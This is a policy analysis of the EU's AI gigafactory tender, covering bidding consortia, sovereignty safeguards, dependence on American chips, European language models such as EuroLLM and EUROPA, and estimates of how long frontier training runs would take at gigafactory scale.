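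Several companies have said they would bid. In Germany they include Deutsche Telekom, the web-hosting company Ionos and Schwarz Digits, the IT arm of the group that owns Lidl, according to Elektronikpraxis' *EU startet KI-Gigafactories* (2026). Polarise (2026), an AI cloud company in Düsseldorf, said it planned to join a consortium. Portugal's planned bid is for a site at Sines, on the Atlantic coast, with up to €200 million of national money, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). It is unclear which of these plans became bids.

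AI Gigafactory Northern is a cross-border example. Its five members are the Finnish network supplier Nokia, the Swedish telecoms operator Telia, the cloud companies Nscale and Verda, and the Estonian energy storage maker Skeleton (Stan, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, 2026). They want to spread the computing over sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden (Evertiq, *Nokia joins consortium planning AI gigafactory across the Nordics and Baltics*, 2026).

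All four countries have signed up for Lot 1, so the consortium has until February. Agence Europe lists Finland as a participating country and the other three only as contributors, so the main site would probably be in Finland. If that site held four fifths of the capacity, it would get €80 million of the EU's first €100 million. Nscale is British, so it can be a member of the consortium but not its coordinator.

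Spreading a bid across several sites is a disadvantage in the scoring. EuroHPC rewards cross-border bids for helping more countries, but the criterion that includes this is worth only 4% of the final score. Size is worth 12.5%, and only sites that reach gigafactory scale count towards it. The smaller Nordic and Baltic sites might therefore add little to the score, though four governments may agree to pay because of them.

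### The sovereignty objection

The Commission presents the gigafactories as a way to make Europe less dependent on foreign technology. Open Future, which works on digital policy, calls this a shaky bet. Before the call opened, the European AI Forum sent a letter urging EuroHPC to be strict about foreign members. It pointed out that the regulation allows EuroHPC to restrict or exclude them if their participation would harm the EU's interests or autonomy (EAIF, 2026).

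The most obvious problem is reliance on American chips. All eleven accelerators on EuroHPC's list of performance scores come from the American companies Nvidia, AMD and Google. The EU has letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, which is also American, but such letters normally don't oblige anyone to deliver. Consortia that buy American chips will also have to comply with any US restrictions on their use, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026).

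EuroHPC says Europe may not be able to supply everything a gigafactory needs, which is hard to dispute for chips. In the tender, EuroHPC encourages bidders to add European chips in the second phase and expects European-controlled software within four years of opening. At the end of those four years, only one year of the first five-year purchase would remain.

A consortium may rent capacity to "hyperscalers", the biggest cloud companies, most of which are American. They can run their part of the site themselves, and the services they sell are exempt from the sovereignty and data-location rules. EuroHPC wants them because they bring in revenue early, which makes a site easier to finance. But the tender's sovereignty rules don't limit how much of a site they can rent, so a gigafactory could rent out most of its chips to an American cloud company in its first years. Bidders do have to show how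 they will widen their customer base over time.

The safeguards are stronger for the site itself. Data from its core operations must stay in the EU, under EU law. The coordinator or the hosting entity must run the critical systems with its own staff in the EU. Users, including the customers of hyperscalers, must pass a security screening. A public body made up of the Commission and the paying states must approve any major change of ownership or purpose, and any sensitive access by foreign companies.

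The coordinator has to be under EU control, but the hosting entity only has to be established in an EU country, so the European subsidiary of an American company could apparently qualify and run the machines. US law can require American companies to hand over data their subsidiaries hold abroad. The tender requires protection against such laws, so the evaluators could mark down or reject this arrangement, but requiring EU control of both the coordinator and the hosting entity would be simpler.

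Sovereignty also carries little weight in the ranking. Its own criterion is worth 6% of the final score, although sovereignty comes up under technical quality too. A bid with the minimum passing mark on the sovereignty criterion would score 2.5 points less than one with full marks, but could make up the difference by being about 10% cheaper.

The European AI Forum wants stricter rules on membership, but these would not solve the chip problem, because a consortium of European companies would still buy from Nvidia or AMD. Limiting the share of each site that hyperscalers can rent would do more to keep capacity available for European users. It would also make the sites harder to finance, and with so little public money guaranteed, that may be why the tender has no such limit.

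## The aim of European frontier models and the means to reach it

Officials say they are buying this computing capacity to give small firms cheap access, reduce Europe's dependence on foreign suppliers, and let European developers train frontier models. These aims have different requirements. Small firms need many short allocations and some technical help, while independence depends on who makes the chips and who controls the sites. A frontier training run occupies one very large cluster for months, which leaves little capacity there for other users.

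### What officials have said

Jensen has talked mostly about independence. In spring 2023 he told HPCwire that EuroHPC's main purpose was "precisely to increase the digital autonomy and sovereignty of the European Union". He discussed European processors, free access for researchers and companies, and quantum computers. He mentioned AI mainly as a way to improve simulations and did not mention language models, although ChatGPT had been out for about five months.

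His emphasis has since moved towards AI and small companies. According to LUMI, he promised more AI Factories at the 2025 EuroHPC Summit but added that quantum computing and traditional supercomputing still mattered. In a later interview, which EuroCC Greece summarised, he presented the factories as support for SMEs, start-ups and researchers. The abstract of his June 2026 talk, *Delivering Europe's Digital Sovereignty* (2026), returns to the theme of 2023. Frontier models are not prominent in any of these sources, but the later ones are summaries, and he may have said more about frontier models than they include.

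The Commission's stated aims have expanded to include frontier models. When EuroHPC JU opened the AI Factory calls in September 2024, it said the factories would help scientists train general-purpose models and give start-ups and SMEs access to AI services. At the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, von der Leyen presented the gigafactories as places to train "AI frontier models", according to Internet Policy Review's *The AI Gigafactory* (2026). In her September 2025 State of the Union address, quoted by Open Future, she combined these aims, calling a European AI "essential for our future independence" and saying the gigafactories would help start-ups train their next models.

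Virkkunen is the most openly ambitious about frontier models. In June 2026 she said of a new EU-backed project that "we can match the best while staying true to our values". ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) reported that on 30 July she called access to computing on this scale "a strategic necessity for Europe". EuroHPC JU announced the tender the same day and promised frontier training, fine-tuning and inference, with a focus on start-ups and SMEs.

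That covers nearly everyone, and it leaves open who comes first when a site is full. Researchers at CAISA, Denmark's national centre for AI in society, complained that there was too little political debate about what the sites are for (University of Copenhagen's *AI gigafactories require political decisions* (2026)). Their complaint is fair, because the tender only asks for best efforts to free up chips for a big training run, so frontier training would probably lose out to other uses at a full site.

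### The models so far

EuroHPC has already supported several language models. Developers usually describe a model's size by its number of parameters, which are mostly its weights.

| Model or project | Parameters | Languages | EuroHPC computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-22B | 22 billion | 35 | 1.68 million GPU hours for the EuroLLM project |
| TildeOpen | 30 billion | 34 | About 2 million GPU hours, if the prize winners shared equally |
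| OpenEuroLLM's Prelude | 9 billion | 36 | Part of a grant of 10 million GPU hours |
| EUROPA (planned) | At least 400 billion | 24 | Up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's capacity for a year |

TildeOpen came out of the Large AI Grand Challenge, a competition the Commission launched in November 2023. In June 2024 Thierry Breton, then a commissioner, gave the awards to four start-ups: Lingua Custodia, Unbabel, Tilde and Textgain. They beat 90 other proposals and shared €1 million and 8 million GPU hours on LUMI and Leonardo, according to LUMI. A fifth company, Multiverse Computing, received 800,000 hours. Each winner had a year to train a model with at least 30 billion parameters (The Quantum Insider's *EU-Funded AI-Boost Project Selects Multiverse Computing to Develop And Train Large-Scale AI* (2024)).

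Tilde, a Latvian language technology company, built a model of exactly that size. Its main problem was data, because far more text exists in English than in Latvian or Maltese. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the developers repeated text from smaller languages and alternated between training phases that used equal amounts of each language and phases that kept the natural proportions. The model compares well with other multilingual models, but this is a much easier test than comparison with the leading models.

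EuroLLM covers all 24 official EU languages and 11 others. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) presents the project's largest model, which can take in about 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at once. The team has another 2 million GPU hours on JUPITER to add speech, images and video, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Europe takes another step toward AI sovereignty with the launch of EuroLLM-22B*.

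OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of universities, companies and computing centres, has the largest grant of the three. In December 2025 it received 10 million GPU hours on four EuroHPC machines, which Magnus Sahlgren of AI Sweden, a consortium member, called "the fuel we need" (2025). A year later the consortium released its first model, Prelude. It trained the model on about 10 trillion tokens, using 1,024 GPUs on Leonardo (OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*). About 80% of the training data is English. OpenEuroLLM calls Prelude experimental and warns that it has not yet trained the model to follow instructions or behave safely. It has also published the data, code and training logs, which makes Prelude useful to other researchers. Its training run for a model with 32 billion parameters is under way or finished.

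None of these models competes with the strongest public models of late 2026, which are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Those models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, whereas Prelude mainly continues a piece of text. Even among models that anyone can download, the best are Chinese.

EUROPA is the first attempt at a much larger model. In February 2026 the Commission opened the Frontier AI Grand Challenge for a model of at least 400 billion parameters that would outperform the best existing models on a range of tasks (European Commission, *Turning strategy into action*, 2026). In June it chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build the model, which is to be open source and cover all official EU languages (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). Virkkunen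 said the project could "match the best".

Mistral, a French company, is Europe's best-known AI developer. ABC News reported in July that it runs one of the EU's largest AI data centres, in Paris, but has not kept pace with OpenAI or Chinese rivals such as DeepSeek. Public supercomputers helped Mistral at the start, and it thanked the operators of Leonardo when it released its first model in 2023.

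### How long a frontier run would take

Leading developers don't publish how much computing they use, so any estimate of training time needs assumptions. This one assumes that a current frontier run takes 2 × 10²⁷ operations, roughly four times outside estimates for the largest models of mid-2025. It also assumes that an H100 does 10¹⁵ operations a second, that training achieves 40% of that speed, and that the whole site works on one run without a break. The number of days is then 2 × 10²⁷ divided by the product of the site's H100-equivalents, 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for each, and 86,400 seconds a day.

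The largest operating AI data centre in September 2026 was xAI's Colossus 2, with 946 MW of power for computing, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. If each of its chips is as fast as 2.5 H100s and needs 2 kW, including its share of the servers and network, the site has the computing power of about 1.2 million H100s.

| Site | H100-equivalents | Time for one frontier run |
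|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 6.6 years |
| Medium gigafactory, first phase | 25,000 | 6.3 years |
| Large gigafactory, first phase | 40,000 | 4 years |
| Medium gigafactory, full size | 75,000 | 2.1 years |
| Large gigafactory, full size | 100,000 | 1.6 years |
| Colossus 2 | About 1.2 million | 7 weeks |

The gigafactory rows use the minimum sizes in the tender. At those sizes, all seven sites together would have 600,000 H100-equivalents, half as many as Colossus 2 has now. JUPITER uses 17 MW of electricity for its speed test (Regione Emilia-Romagna's *AI Factories and High Performance Computing*), less than a fiftieth of the power at Colossus 2.

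The weakest assumption is the size of the training run. If a frontier model needs only a fifth as much computing, a full-size large gigafactory could train one in about four months, and JUPITER in 16 months. Training with 8-bit numbers could also nearly halve all the times in the table. But no European site would come close to Colossus 2, which would speed up just as much.

The first gigafactory would open in about autumn 2028 if selection takes place in early 2027 and building takes 18 months, and a medium site could well open later. The original target was mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold is growing 2.5-fold a year. If training runs grow at that rate, they will be about five times as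 large by autumn 2028. A large gigafactory would then need about 20 years to complete one run with its first-phase capacity, or eight at full size.

Nobody would attempt that, since the model would be obsolete long before it was finished. But a bidder could build well above the minimum. The 150 MW expected at a large site would power about 50,000 Rubin chips if each needs 3 kW. That is over 360,000 H100-equivalents by EuroHPC's generous scoring. Such a site could complete a 2026 frontier training run in about five months and a 2028 one in a little over two years. It would have to stop serving commercial customers throughout the run, which a privately financed site is unlikely to do.

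The Commission's language is sometimes much more ambitious than this. In its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, quoted in Hess (2026), it expects gigafactories to train models with "hundreds of trillions of parameters". Common rules of thumb are that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, and that a model should be trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. On that basis, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would take about 950 years to train a model with 100 trillion parameters, all active for every token. Designs that use only some of their parameters at a time would take far less time, but the phrase is still best read as rhetoric.

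EUROPA's target is realistic by comparison. If EuroHPC's machines have about 40,000 H100-equivalents in total, 2.5% of that capacity is 1,000, which would provide roughly 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. The Commission encourages a "mixture-of-experts" design, which uses only part of the model for each token. With a tenth of its 400 billion parameters active, EUROPA could train on about 50 trillion tokens, five times as many as Prelude.

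The consortium can probably build a model of the required size. To match the best models, it would need much more computing power from elsewhere or far more efficient methods, since its allocation is less than a hundredth of the computing assumed for a frontier training run. The number of parameters was a poor target because a developer can reach it without coming close to the frontier.

### Is computing the main limit?

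Virkkunen and Sahlgren both treat computing power as what Europe's developers lack. The 94 proposals for the first grand challenge support this view, at least in showing that many small companies wanted time on these machines. A Commission report from June 2026, quoted by ABC News, describes European providers as "struggling to work at the frontier" and warns that Europe will continue to rely on American ones. The table above also supports Virkkunen and Sahlgren's view, since a developer without a very large cluster cannot train a frontier model, however good its staff.

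But a lack of computing power does not explain why the models so far are so small. By the same rule of thumb, Prelude took about 5.5 × 10²³ operations, which the whole of JUPITER could do in 16 hours. No project gets the whole of JUPITER, but OpenEuroLLM's 10 million GPU hours should be enough for more than ten such runs, even if the average chip is only half as fast as an H100. The consortium also had to collect data in 36 languages, build its software and run many smaller experiments, and more GPU hours would not have made most of that work much faster.

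Money is a tighter limit at the frontier, though it is hard to separate from computing because it buys chips. The United States attracts by far the largest share of private AI investment, according to a 2025 Federal Reserve assessment that ABC News cites. Electricity in the EU can also cost two or three times as much as in the US or China, according to the Commission's June report. The €1 billion that the EU has committed so far does little to close this gap. Talent matters too, and Lemke and Schneider found that few AI Factories are near a major talent centre.

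Others doubt that enough customers will come. Cytera (2026), in *Europe's Gigafactory Miracle — or Mirage?*, welcomes faster access to computing but argues that a subsidised site without paying users would mainly be an expensive way to buy American chips and software. He would rather see Europe strengthen what it is already good at, such as the Dutch company ASML's chipmaking machines, so that other countries depend on Europe in turn. The tender welcomes hyperscalers as early customers, which Open Future sees as an apparent admission that European demand may not fill the sites at first. Neither Cytera nor Open Future has figures for how much European companies would buy, and the Commission does not seem to either, so the argument about demand is still largely guesswork.

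In *EU Plans for AI (Giga)Factories*, Kyosovska and Renda (2025) question whether the locations, the hardware and the kind of AI likely to run on it suit the Commission's goals. The kind of AI matters most here because, if European demand is mainly for small specialised models and for running existing ones, companies will need reliable inference more than one huge cluster. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Built for Purpose?* notes that the Commission explicitly wants the gigafactories to train and deploy frontier models, and they are better equipped for deployment than for training.

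Smaller models are useful in their own right. A hospital or ministry that works in Latvian may care more about good Latvian and control of its data than about the hardest programming tasks, and it can afford to run a model with 30 billion parameters locally. Training TildeOpen took about 2 million GPU hours, which the AI Factories can provide without a gigafactory. The hospital would still want a much stronger model for difficult work, and for now that model would be American or Chinese, even if it ran at a European site.
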